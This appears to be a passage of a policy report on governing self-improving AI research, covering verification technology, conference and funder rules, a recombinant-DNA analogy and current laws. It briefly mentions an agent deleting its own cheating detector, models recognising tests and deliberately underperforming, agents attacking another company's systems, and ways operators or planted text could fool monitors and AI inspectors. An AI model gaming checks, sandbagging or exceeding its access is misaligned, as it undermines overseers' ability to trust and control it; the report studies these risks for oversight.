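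It is unclear whether any of these programmes would treat a self-improvement experiment differently from other machine-learning research. A group running experiment A could probably apply in the usual way. Experiment B would need stronger isolation and someone able to stop it at any hour, and a general-purpose supercomputer may not provide these.

Shared testing software is further along. Britain's AISI released Inspect, an open-source toolkit, in 2024. A tester supplies tasks, an agent to attempt them and a scoring rule. Inspect can run the agent's code in a sandbox, log each attempt and ask for approval before the agent uses a tool. It would suit experiment A well, but its logs are ordinary files that the user can edit, and the sandbox's safety depends on the user's settings.

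| Resource | Capacity | Who may use it | Self-improvement experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Partners' machines | US researchers and educators | No known special rule or support |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI, plus Dawn | Academics and smaller companies, by application | No known special rule or support |
| EuroHPC | About 24,000 chips in JUPITER, plus other machines | European researchers, companies and public bodies | No known special rule or support |
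| Inspect | Software only | Anyone | Possible; the user must add the safeguards |

### The Institute for Progress plan

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for new infrastructure. IFP published it on 6 August, a month after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to limit the pace of automated AI research.

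Fist and colleagues find some evidence that companies are getting close to automating their research, but think the resulting acceleration and its dangers are much less certain. They therefore favour measures that would cost little or still be useful if the dangers never appeared. Their 23 recommendations include company transparency, better cyber defences, tighter chip export controls and talks with China. They also want at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's body for testing AI models.

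Six of the recommendations concern verification technology, which is the hardware, software and procedures that let outsiders confirm how a developer is using its computers. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on it. IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC) to decide what companies and governments will need to verify and by when, and then fund the work. CAISI would lead it jointly with industry. Philanthropists could set it up alone, but IFP thinks rival developers may not cooperate closely without government leadership. IFP accepts that American leadership might make other governments trust the technology less, but considers speed more important. This is a gamble, because an agreement with China would need technology that China trusts.

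AIVEC would coordinate hardware testbeds, where engineers could build verification devices, tamper with them and break them. It would also launch prizes for narrow problems, such as inferring what kind of work a data centre is doing from its power use and other readings. An earlier series of cryptography prizes paid out more than $4 million and produced average speed-ups of 2.3 to 11.3 times, depending on the category.

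A larger contest would give each team a small cluster and have the teams agree on mock limits. Teams would win prizes for breaking the limits undetected or for catching another team doing so. One possible limit would allow reinforcement learning only for making models more aligned. IFP concedes that compliance with this limit may be impossible to verify even in principle, which suggests that rules permitting self-improvement only for good purposes may also be hard to enforce. It also warns that no contest can match the attackers a major state could assemble.

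After that, AIVEC would coordinate a pilot data centre in which outsiders could verify all the work. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would build complete prototypes, as it once did for detecting nuclear tests, and NSF would pay for the underlying science. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared data centres abroad, because inspecting the known ones achieves little if a country has hidden others.

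| Proposal | Who would lead | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AIVEC | CAISI and industry | No estimate |
| Hardware testbeds | AIVEC, with donated hardware | More than $3 million for one rack-scale system; perhaps tens of millions for an ideal cluster |
| Prizes | CAISI, with philanthropic money | No estimate |
| Verifiable data centre | AIVEC, with industry and non-profits | No estimate |
| Research programmes | DARPA and NSF | NSF could draw on $1.5 billion already set aside over ten years for a wider programme |
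| Monitoring of foreign computing | Intelligence agencies | No estimate |

As of early December 2026, AIVEC appears to be only a proposal. The start-up Lucid Computing is among those developing the idea for the larger contest.

### How outsiders could check a cluster

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. A verifier has to confirm that the operator did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that it accounts for all use of known data centres, and that no hidden data centres exist. Evidence could come from the chips, network devices, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence. Baker and colleagues think the sources that rely on people could provide some assurance soon, but that operators could probably get round the technical ones until engineers improve them.

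Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a network device for this purpose. A check using it would work as follows:

1. The device sits on every link between the data centre and the outside world. It computes a hash of all the traffic, and it scrambles details such as packet timing that could carry hidden messages.
2. The auditor receives the hashes but not the traffic. The operator stores the traffic and can watch the auditor's line to confirm that only hashes leave.
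3. Later the auditor picks some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a separate cluster that the auditor trusts.
4. That cluster confirms that the data match the hashes, repeats the declared computation and checks it against the rules.
5. The auditor learns whether the work passed, but never sees the prompts, code or weights.

If an operator misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. As with any sampling, the checks would probably miss a single false record.

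The main purpose is to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the data centre. A hidden successor model could still exist inside, but if the operator used it to answer customers, rerunning their requests with the declared model should give different answers.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed their device but not yet built it. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus fairly cheap parts. The later steps depend on other people's work. Repeating a computation exactly is also difficult, because chips can give slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, mentions a prototype that solves this problem for running models.

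Two other methods could identify which model produced an answer. Confidential computing, which some AI chips offer, lets a chip issue a signed report of the software and model it has loaded. Verifiers have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and current versions are unsuited to the largest models. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a certain model produced a certain answer, without revealing the model's weights. Producing the proof has usually taken many orders of magnitude more computing than producing the answer, though researchers are narrowing the gap.

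### What power sensors can detect

With an outside sensor, the verifier does not have to trust the operator's chips or software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip was idle, running a small language model or training one. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of the permitted work, which was idling and running the model. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among this work, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

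If every chip in a machine the size of Isambard-AI produced false alarms at that rate, there would be about 620 an hour (5,448 chips / 8.8 hours). One alarm is far too few to estimate a rate, and a verifier could wait until several chips raised the alarm together. Still, a method that works well on one chip may not work well on a whole cluster.

The detector also needs complete, uncontaminated recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left an activity out of the recordings, the detector usually gave constant alarms, which a verifier would notice. When training had contaminated the recordings, the detector could miss hidden training without any warning. Running known training as a check exposes some of these failures, but not all.

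A meter on a whole data centre would be easier to install. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls regularly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such readings in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. With one observation every five minutes, that rate would still mean about three false alarms a day (288 × 0.01).

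Watching for a whole day works better, and allowed Kimpson and colleagues to catch at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise they found, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training, that disguise also increased the computing an operator needed by between 93% and 267%. Nobody has yet repeated these results with measurements from a real data centre, and other workloads with a similar rhythm also set off the detector.

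| Method | What the verifier gets | What it can establish | What stays secret | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network hashes | Fingerprints of traffic | Whether sampled records match the traffic | Prompts, code and weights | Design |
| Repeating the work | A verdict from a trusted cluster | Whether the declared model gave the recorded answers | Everything but the verdict | Prototype for running models |
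| Confidential computing | A signed report from the chip | What software and model the chip loaded | Weights and data | In commercial chips |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A mathematical proof | Which model produced an answer | Weights | Works, but slowly |
| Current probe | Current to one chip | Whether its activity departs from permitted work | Almost everything | Measured on one chip |
| Facility meter | Total power use | Whether a large training run is likely | Almost everything | Simulated |

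### Why nobody can yet verify a limit on self-improvement

Chen and colleagues conclude that the technical literature does not yet offer a way to show "that a training loop is not self-improving past a threshold". Better sensors alone would not fill this gap. In experiment A, the agent keeps rewriting itself, but the model's weights never change. All the computing consists of running a model, so even a perfect detector of hidden training would find nothing. In experiment B, the start-up openly declares its training, and the open question is what that training achieves.

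Suppose a rule limited a chain of successors to a total gain of *τ* on some test. The developer would have to show that, for every version *k*,

*s*(*M*ₖ) − *s*(*M*₀) ≤ *τ*

where *M*₀ is the original model and *s* is its true ability. The verifier would need a complete list of the versions, proof that each tested version is the one the developer actually used, and a test that reveals a model's full ability. Hashes and repeated computations could eventually supply the list and the proof. The test is the real obstacle, because Scher notes that nobody can currently put an upper limit on what an AI can do, and that models are getting better at recognising tests. A low score may mean only that the testers failed to bring out the model's ability.

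Even a perfect test of ability would not show whether a system was getting better at making improvements. To test for that, a verifier could have each version improve the same simple agent for the same number of rounds and compare the gains, much as *Hyperagents* did. Repeating this for every version would take a lot of computing, and a model could still deliberately underperform.

IFP also suggests using an AI inspector that both sides trust. It would read the developer's code and records, report only whether the developer had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. The inspector could cover experiment A, because it could read the changes to the scaffold. But the developer might plant text designed to mislead it, and it would have to judge which changes mattered.

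Until such methods exist, an auditor with a complete set of saved versions and a separately stored hash of the acceptance test could at least check whether the test had changed, how many successors a run produced and whether the run stayed within its computing budget. These facts would show whether the start-up in B had kept to its plan, but they do not limit how much a system can improve, because a small change can sometimes bring a large gain.

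### Objections to a shared facility

The facility might spread dangerous know-how. Small experiments would add little to this risk, since hundreds of papers already explain the methods. Scher considers a cluster of fewer than eight H100s effectively undetectable, so refusing to host an experiment that small would not prevent it, while hosting it would at least let staff monitor it. The risk is greater when a project produces something others can reuse, such as a much stronger successor or a large set of training environments. The facility could publish its tests and the faults it finds without releasing those products.

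A shared facility would also be a target for theft. Stolen copies of public open-weight models would do no harm, but hidden tests and improved successors to those models would be worth stealing. Verification devices can make the problem worse, because some give attackers another way in. IFP therefore wants to keep the verifiable data centre separate from one built for the strictest security, a standard that no commercial AI data centre comes close to meeting. These risks are a good reason to keep frontier weights out of a shared facility.

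Monitoring also carries a political risk. Scher warns that governments could misuse some verification methods to suppress legitimate research or watch people. A facility would avoid much of this risk if it logged only what happens in its sandboxes, not what researchers do elsewhere.

Critics are largely right that public facilities will lag behind private ones. In the United States, demand from researchers and the cost of hardware are both outpacing public investment, according to the National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*. IFP also estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by around eight months, and frontier models could change a lot in that time if AI is speeding up its own development. The delay matters less for building sandboxes and acceptance tests, which researchers can try out by planting faults in older models. But before a regulator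 relies on such a test for frontier systems, an embedded assessor should repeat it on one of them.

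## Rules set by conferences, funders and standards bodies

A good sandbox or acceptance test does little for safety if researchers can skip it. Conferences, funders, universities, cloud providers, industry bodies and insurers each control something researchers want, and could ask for safeguards in return. So far they have written almost no rules specifically for self-improving AI, and the institutions with the most influence over universities have little over frontier developers.

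### Conferences

For its 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement, ICLR required authors to disclose all sources of research funding. It banned AI-generated papers but accepted AI-generated systems, demos and experiments if authors clearly disclosed them. The organisers welcomed work on safety and rollback, and wanted to discuss how to "design, evaluate, and govern" self-improvement loops, in the words of ICLR's description. But under the submission rules, authors did not have to say what sandbox they had used, who could stop the run or whether anything had gone wrong.

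The main machine-learning conferences' ethics policies leave the same gap. ICLR has a code of ethics that authors must follow, and ICML asks for a statement of a paper's wider impact. NeurIPS has a code of ethics and a checklist, which in 2025 asked whether research on people had ethics approval and what safeguards accompanied the release of models with a high risk of misuse. Experiment A, in which a university group's agent rewrites its own scaffold, doesn't study people and might release nothing riskier than a coding tool, so the group could answer every question truthfully without describing how it contains the agent.

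Conference reviewers see an experiment only after it has finished, and authors they reject can post the paper online the same day. A company that keeps its methods secret doesn't need a conference to accept its work. Still, conferences could make good reporting normal with little effort by asking for half a page on what the system could change, what network access it had, who could stop it and what went wrong. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers published much of this without being asked. Reviewers would have to treat an honestly reported accident as a useful finding, or authors would soon stop reporting accidents.

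### Money, staff, computing and insurance

Funders can set conditions before an experiment starts and stop paying partway through. Universities can discipline staff and control their own networks, but their ethics boards mostly review research on human subjects and would usually have no authority over A.

Cloud providers can stop experiment B, in which a start-up's open-weight model trains a chain of successors on a rented cluster, faster than anyone else because they can switch off the machines. Their usage policies forbid attacks on other people's systems, but training a successor is an ordinary paid use of their machines. They would also be awkward supervisors because Amazon, Google and Microsoft build their own AI models, so the start-up would have to describe its methods to a competitor.

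Huxiu's Chinese essay *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), which proposed the five risk tiers, also proposed compulsory liability insurance matched to the tier. Insurers could then require a tested sandbox, much as they require sprinklers in a warehouse. But they need an accident rate to set a price, and the known rates differ widely. If each incident cost $1 million, the break-even premium would be about $82,000 per run at the rate in the AI Security Institute's tests and $43 at the rate in Anthropic's. Some insurers may decline to offer cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Compulsory insurance could therefore amount to a ban for any group that cannot find cover.

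| Body | What it can withhold | Whom it influences most | Special rules for self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences | Publication and prestige | Academics | Workshop disclosure rules, none on containment |
| Funders | Grants | Academics | None known |
| Universities | Jobs, networks and approval | Academics | None known |
| Cloud providers | Computing | Start-ups | None known |
| Industry bodies | Membership | Frontier developers | None known |
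| Insurers | Cover | Start-ups | None known |

### Industry bodies and the September accord

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by large AI developers. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists four areas of work: biological risks, cyber risks, AI security and safety frameworks. The Forum's first report on applying safety frameworks to a specific risk, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), was about cyberattacks. A similar report on automated AI research would be useful because the companies' thresholds for it are hard to compare.

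In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement that its members use to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. They could also use it to warn one another about accidents in self-improvement experiments. IFP suggests using the Forum to revive the industry's former practice of publishing how its models work. But the Forum depends on its members' support, so it would struggle to impose a rule they dislike.

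On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports.

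Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Londono (2026) calls the accord largely a positive step towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

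If the January standards do not mention agents that do a company's own research, an auditor could approve the company's controls without looking at experiment C, in which agents run most of the research for a frontier developer's next model. The accord also does not cover universities or start-ups.

### Standards that come close

International standards say little about self-modifying systems. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how organisations manage AI, notes that systems that keep learning while in use need special consideration. A company can be certified under it, but the certificate covers how the company manages AI, not the safety of any particular successor system.

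American medical-device rules are more concrete. The Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI device file a plan that describes future changes, their possible effects and how the maker will test them. Once the agency approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. A similar plan would suit A, where researchers know which files the agent may edit, but would suit B less well because nobody can list a successor's abilities in advance.

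The most relevant American document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance on accidents during training that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October. CAISI, which is part of NIST, appears in the guidance as CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its name, so it has apparently been renamed. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the wider campaign behind that wording.

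Under the guidance, developers should give agents only the access they need, limit communication between them and route any network traffic through a monitored gateway. Developers should watch especially for ways to copy model weights, and expect agents to often find and exploit configuration mistakes. After an accident, developers should verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume.

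The guidance defines an incident much more broadly than California does. It includes significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls, even during development or when no outsider is affected. That arguably covers what the Darwin Gödel Machine agent did when it deleted its cheating detector. The guidance also defines near misses. But none of its ten headings concerns approving a successor or checking that the successor is still safe, and it is mainly for organisations running highly capable agents with little supervision. The guidance fits C well, but it fits B only if the start-up's model is capable enough.

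NIST is preparing more guidance. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people and lists an update to the agency's general incident-response guidelines among its future work. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), also from NIST, invites comments until 22 February on a draft about measuring what people gain from using AI. During that 90-day consultation, the Darwin Gödel Machine could produce more than 500 agents at its original pace. Standards for self-improvement will have to set out methods that still work when the model changes, because a list of specific tests could be out of date before the comment period ends.

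### The guidelines CAISI could write

IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines for managing rapid improvement in AI capabilities before it happens. CAISI would take public input from American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and newer companies such as Thinking Machines, as well as from foreign developers, chip firms such as Nvidia, and evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. The list is not meant to be complete, but it omits universities and small start-ups. CAISI should consult them too, because otherwise the guidelines will probably assume security teams that these groups do not have.

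| What IFP wants in the guidelines | Closest work from CAISI so far |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk during automated AI research | None announced |
| Commitments to act if a model reaches a given capability or risk | None announced |
| Required human oversight, including of models that keep learning in use | None specific to self-improvement |
| Preferred alignment and security techniques | October guidance, mainly on security |
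| The split of resources between capabilities and safety research | None announced |
| Research routes that pose less risk | None announced |
| Specifications for monitoring and controlling agents | October guidance; earlier requests for information |

The thresholds matter most, and IFP gives several examples without endorsing them. One is a set rate of improvement on reasoning tests that models have not yet mastered. Others are an AI system that can efficiently break a widely used encryption method, one that can design an effective biological weapon cheap enough to make with commercial equipment, and misalignment incidents that together cause a given amount of harm.

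Only the first of these measures self-improvement. A model could break encryption without having improved itself, and a fast self-improvement loop could run for months before producing anything that dangerous. The harm-based threshold has a worse problem, because it applies only after the damage is done. CAISI would need to measure speed as well as danger, and agreeing on speed will probably be hard, given the disputes over Anthropic's pace. CAISI could at least draw on others' work, including Jackson's at the Institute for Security and Technology.

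If a company crossed a threshold, officials and companies would consider moving researchers and computing power from automated AI research into safety, society's defences or wider use of existing AI. The guidelines would explain how to do that while keeping the companies commercially viable. IFP does not think today's automation justifies such a shift, and it does not ask anyone to commit to one. It sees the main value in planning for the "day after" an explosive rise in capabilities. A company could easily ignore a plan it never agreed to follow, especially once following it became expensive. But writing the plan would force people to debate definitions while less is at stake.

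As of early December 2026, CAISI appears not to have started on these guidelines.

### How biologists made rules for recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, which then copied it. Nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the voluntary pause.

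In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if containment matched the estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait. They had very little data, so they ranked hazards by informed guesswork. They judged DNA from bacteria that already swap genes to be fairly safe, and DNA from primates to be riskier because it might carry viruses that infect people.

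The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biomedical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. It defined four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory (P1) to a sealed one with airlocks (P4). It also defined three levels of biological containment (EK1 to EK3), which used increasingly weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers could use a lower level of one kind if they used a higher level of the other. Some experiments with primate DNA, for example, needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3.

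Each institution also needed a local committee to check its facilities and procedures. Today these biosafety committees must have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution.

NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke its recombinant DNA guidelines, although they were not law. It later applied them to every recombinant DNA project at any institution that took NIH money for such work, including projects funded by others. This made the institution answerable for each of its laboratories. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles lost federal grants because he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval.

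The guidelines were voluntary for companies without NIH money. Congress considered several bills to cover these companies in the late 1970s and passed none, though Cambridge, Massachusetts made the rules binding on everyone in the city. This difference in obligations soon affected a race to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1978 a Harvard group took its experiment to a British military laboratory at Porton Down to get the highest level of containment. Genentech, a young private company, and its partners won the race with chemically synthesised DNA, which the restrictions on natural human genes did not cover.

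NIH relaxed the guidelines from 1978 onwards as evidence grew that most of the work was safe. This could mean that the scientists had worried too much, or that rules that could be loosened were the right response to uncertainty.

### What carries over to self-improving AI

Public funders have far less leverage now than in 1976, when private firms were the exception. The two NSF programmes for shared AI computing total $135 million, while investors put more than 20 times that into self-improvement start-ups in half a year. Private firms do the leading work in AI, so a rule that binds only publicly funded groups would miss most of the danger.

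A voluntary pause would also be harder to arrange than in 1974, when Berg and his colleagues could choose not to do their own experiments. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who signed the July letter from AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), wants laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government gets involved. His proposal is similar in spirit to the 1974 pause, but employees cannot pause their employer's research by themselves.

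A self-improvement loop is also easier to copy than a modified bacterium, because anyone can download it and run it on a rented machine, without a laboratory. The agent in A is partly equivalent to the weakened bacterium, since it cannot work without a model on a company's servers. A stolen copy of the scaffold is of little use until the thief buys access to a model. B has no such protection, because the start-up holds the complete weights and a thief would get them too.

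Hazards are also harder to rank in self-improving AI than in biology. Biologists could rank them by the source of the DNA and the organism receiving it, which changed little during an experiment. A self-improving system may start an experiment at a low level of risk and move to a higher one partway through. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure capabilities and assess risks.

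But the biologists of 1975 were also guessing, and they still made usable rules. Their most valuable idea was probably to begin with rough levels and revise them. Their practice of trading one kind of containment for another is also worth copying. A group could use a more capable model if it gave up network access, or keep network access if it used a weaker model. A university that accepts public computing for one self-improvement experiment should have to apply the same rules to all such experiments it runs, whoever funds them. That would at least keep a professor from avoiding the rules by moving the riskiest project to a private grant.

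### What a university committee would ask

A review committee modelled on the biosafety committees would include someone who can read the code, at least two people from outside the university and nobody from the project. It could ask a research group the following questions:

1. What may the system change, and what decides whether a change stays?
2. How capable is the strongest model in the loop, and who tested it?
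3. Which networks, accounts, money and other people's systems can it reach?
4. Who outside the project has tried to break the sandbox?
5. Who can stop the run at night or over a weekend?
6. Which results would make the group stop, or come back for a new review?
7. What will the group publish, keep or delete afterwards?
8. Which accidents and near misses will it report, and to whom?

The answers for A would fit on two pages, and a colleague could check them in an afternoon. A project like B would need more discussion of the second and seventh questions. If the group publishes the weights of a much more capable successor, neither the group nor the committee can take them back.

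The case against creating such committees is fairly strong. They would add the most work where the danger is smallest, since frontier developers would not have to submit to their review. A student who found the process slow could run the experiment on a privately rented cloud machine, and a good researcher might leave for a company. A committee that meets monthly could delay a two-week experiment for longer than the experiment takes. Its members may also refuse harmless work if they learn that people blame them for accidents but not for delays.

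There are also few qualified reviewers. If each of the 110 papers at the ICLR workshop had needed three reviewers for four hours each, the reviews would have taken 1,320 hours, or about eight months of one person's time. Reviewing only one in ten papers in full would have taken just over three weeks.

Experience at Stanford suggests that review can be lighter. In 2020 its institute for human-centred AI began releasing certain grants only after a panel had discussed the project's risks to society with the researchers. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, and 58% of the researchers who answered a survey said the process had influenced their project's design. The survey recorded only the opinions of those who chose to answer, and the panel considered social harms, not containment. Still, requiring a discussion before releasing funds seems to have changed some projects without driving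 researchers away.

A separate committee at every university is therefore hard to justify now. Groups like A could file their answers with the department and start work at once, with occasional spot checks. A panel shared among universities could review projects that train weights, use a model near the frontier or give an agent open network access. Funders could require this without a new law by paying for the panel and releasing a project's money only when its answers are on file.

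## What governments can require and enforce

Frontier developers and start-ups with rich investors do not need public grants, so governments can compel them only through law. Several governments now have laws that cover work inside AI laboratories, but few of these laws let officials inspect that work, and even fewer let anyone stop an experiment.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. They must also regularly send the state a summary of how they assess those risks. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* points out that self-improvement experiments count as internal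 use, so a covered company must report on the experiments' risks before it releases anything.

IFP notes that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires any disclosure specific to automated AI research. SB 53 also gives California no power to inspect a laboratory or halt a run. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which a company with a $1 billion annual research budget spends in less than nine hours.

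Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a newsletter essay from February 2026, compares the two state laws to requiring companies to publish accounts in a world without auditors. Early drafts of both laws required audits, but lawmakers removed the requirement. The essay describes the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that OpenAI said had helped to build itself. Within a day, an organisation called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The two sides could only argue about it online, because no trusted body existed to check whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. California does not appear to have taken any developer to court under SB 53 so far.

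New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes duties similar to California's. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess developers, and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus on making developers publish and follow safety frameworks. If so, California's example matters well beyond the state, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) also argues, and other governments that copy its law may also fail to require audits.

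### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has refused to sign. The code lists automating AI research and self-improvement among the model capabilities that can create systemic risk. Signatories must always assess four risks, including loss of control.

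The Act only partly covers internal experiments. It exempts research and development on a model before the model goes on the market, although the code expects signatories to assess risks throughout the development of a model they plan to sell in Europe. A research model that never leaves the company could escape the Act, even if it does most of the work of building the company's next product. The Act's preamble leaves some room to argue otherwise, because it exempts purely internal use only where that use is not essential to a product or service for others. Using a model to train the company's next product is arguably essential, but no court has ruled on this.

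The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger powers than California. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, and ask for access to source code. The Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have fined a model developer yet. A recall would remove a model from the European market but would not stop experiments outside the EU.

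### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It has no statutory power to demand a model, enter a laboratory or stop a training run. A developer that dislikes its findings can stop cooperating, so AISI's access depends on its being useful to the companies whose models it tests.

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public, but not to organisations that develop AI without offering it publicly. Some providers must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

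A separate Chinese regulation on research ethics does cover laboratory work. Since December 2023, it has required universities, institutes and companies that do ethically sensitive AI research to have a review committee, and outside experts must re-examine projects on an official list. The list includes highly autonomous decision systems for uses that put safety or health at risk. It doesn't name self-improvement, so a committee could reasonably decide either way on whether it covers a chain of self-trained successors. Still, this regulation is the closest any of these governments has come to requiring the kind of university committee that American biologists have.

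### Licensing in Washington without a licensing law

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, also relies on voluntary agreements. Congress set aside only about $10 million for it in the 2026 budget. IFP proposes at least $84 million a year, which would pay for 184 staff at about $457,000 each, including computing and other costs. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, has suggested $50–100 million. IFP considers CAISI's independence more important than its size. IFP wants CAISI to have direct access to a senior White House or cabinet official, staff stationed inside AI companies, and contracts to support the companies' safety work, for example by subsidising computing for alignment teams.

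Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the federal government has meanwhile found a stronger tool. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies that saw a competitor forced to withdraw its models will probably treat the next voluntary request as mandatory.

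Export controls are quick because the department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without making a public rule. But they are poorly suited to self-improvement. If a company's model trains its successor in a Californian data centre, the company exports nothing, although showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as an export. Withdrawing a model from customers does not by itself stop the company's own researchers from using it, and could free computing power for their experiments.

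The September accord with President Trump, which Duball describes as a continuation of self-regulation, creates no legal penalty.

| Jurisdiction | Does it reach internal experiments? | Who inspects? | What can officials stop? | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, through frameworks and risk summaries | Nobody | Nothing | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Yes, much as in California | A new state office assesses developers | Nothing | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
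| European Union | Partly | AI Office | A model's availability in the EU | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Britain | Only by agreement | AISI, by agreement | Nothing | None |
| China | Ethics review of sensitive research | Review committees and regulators | Public services and some research | Mainly suspension, fines and loss of funding |
| US federal government | Only by agreement | CAISI, by agreement | Exports, and in practice releases | Fines and prison for export violations |

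### Three bills in Congress

Three federal bills would go further, but none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets on 3 January will have to be reintroduced.

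The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. The July 2026 version would have required developers to explain in a public framework how they consider risk assessments before using a model internally, and to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, notes that it would have allowed the department to suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. The bill would also have overridden some new state laws. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containment after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version sets no binding federal safety standards, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original,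 has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would turn the administration's current practice into law and at least give companies written rules. But approval at release comes late for self-improvement, because a model could train several generations of successors inside the company before anyone applied for approval.

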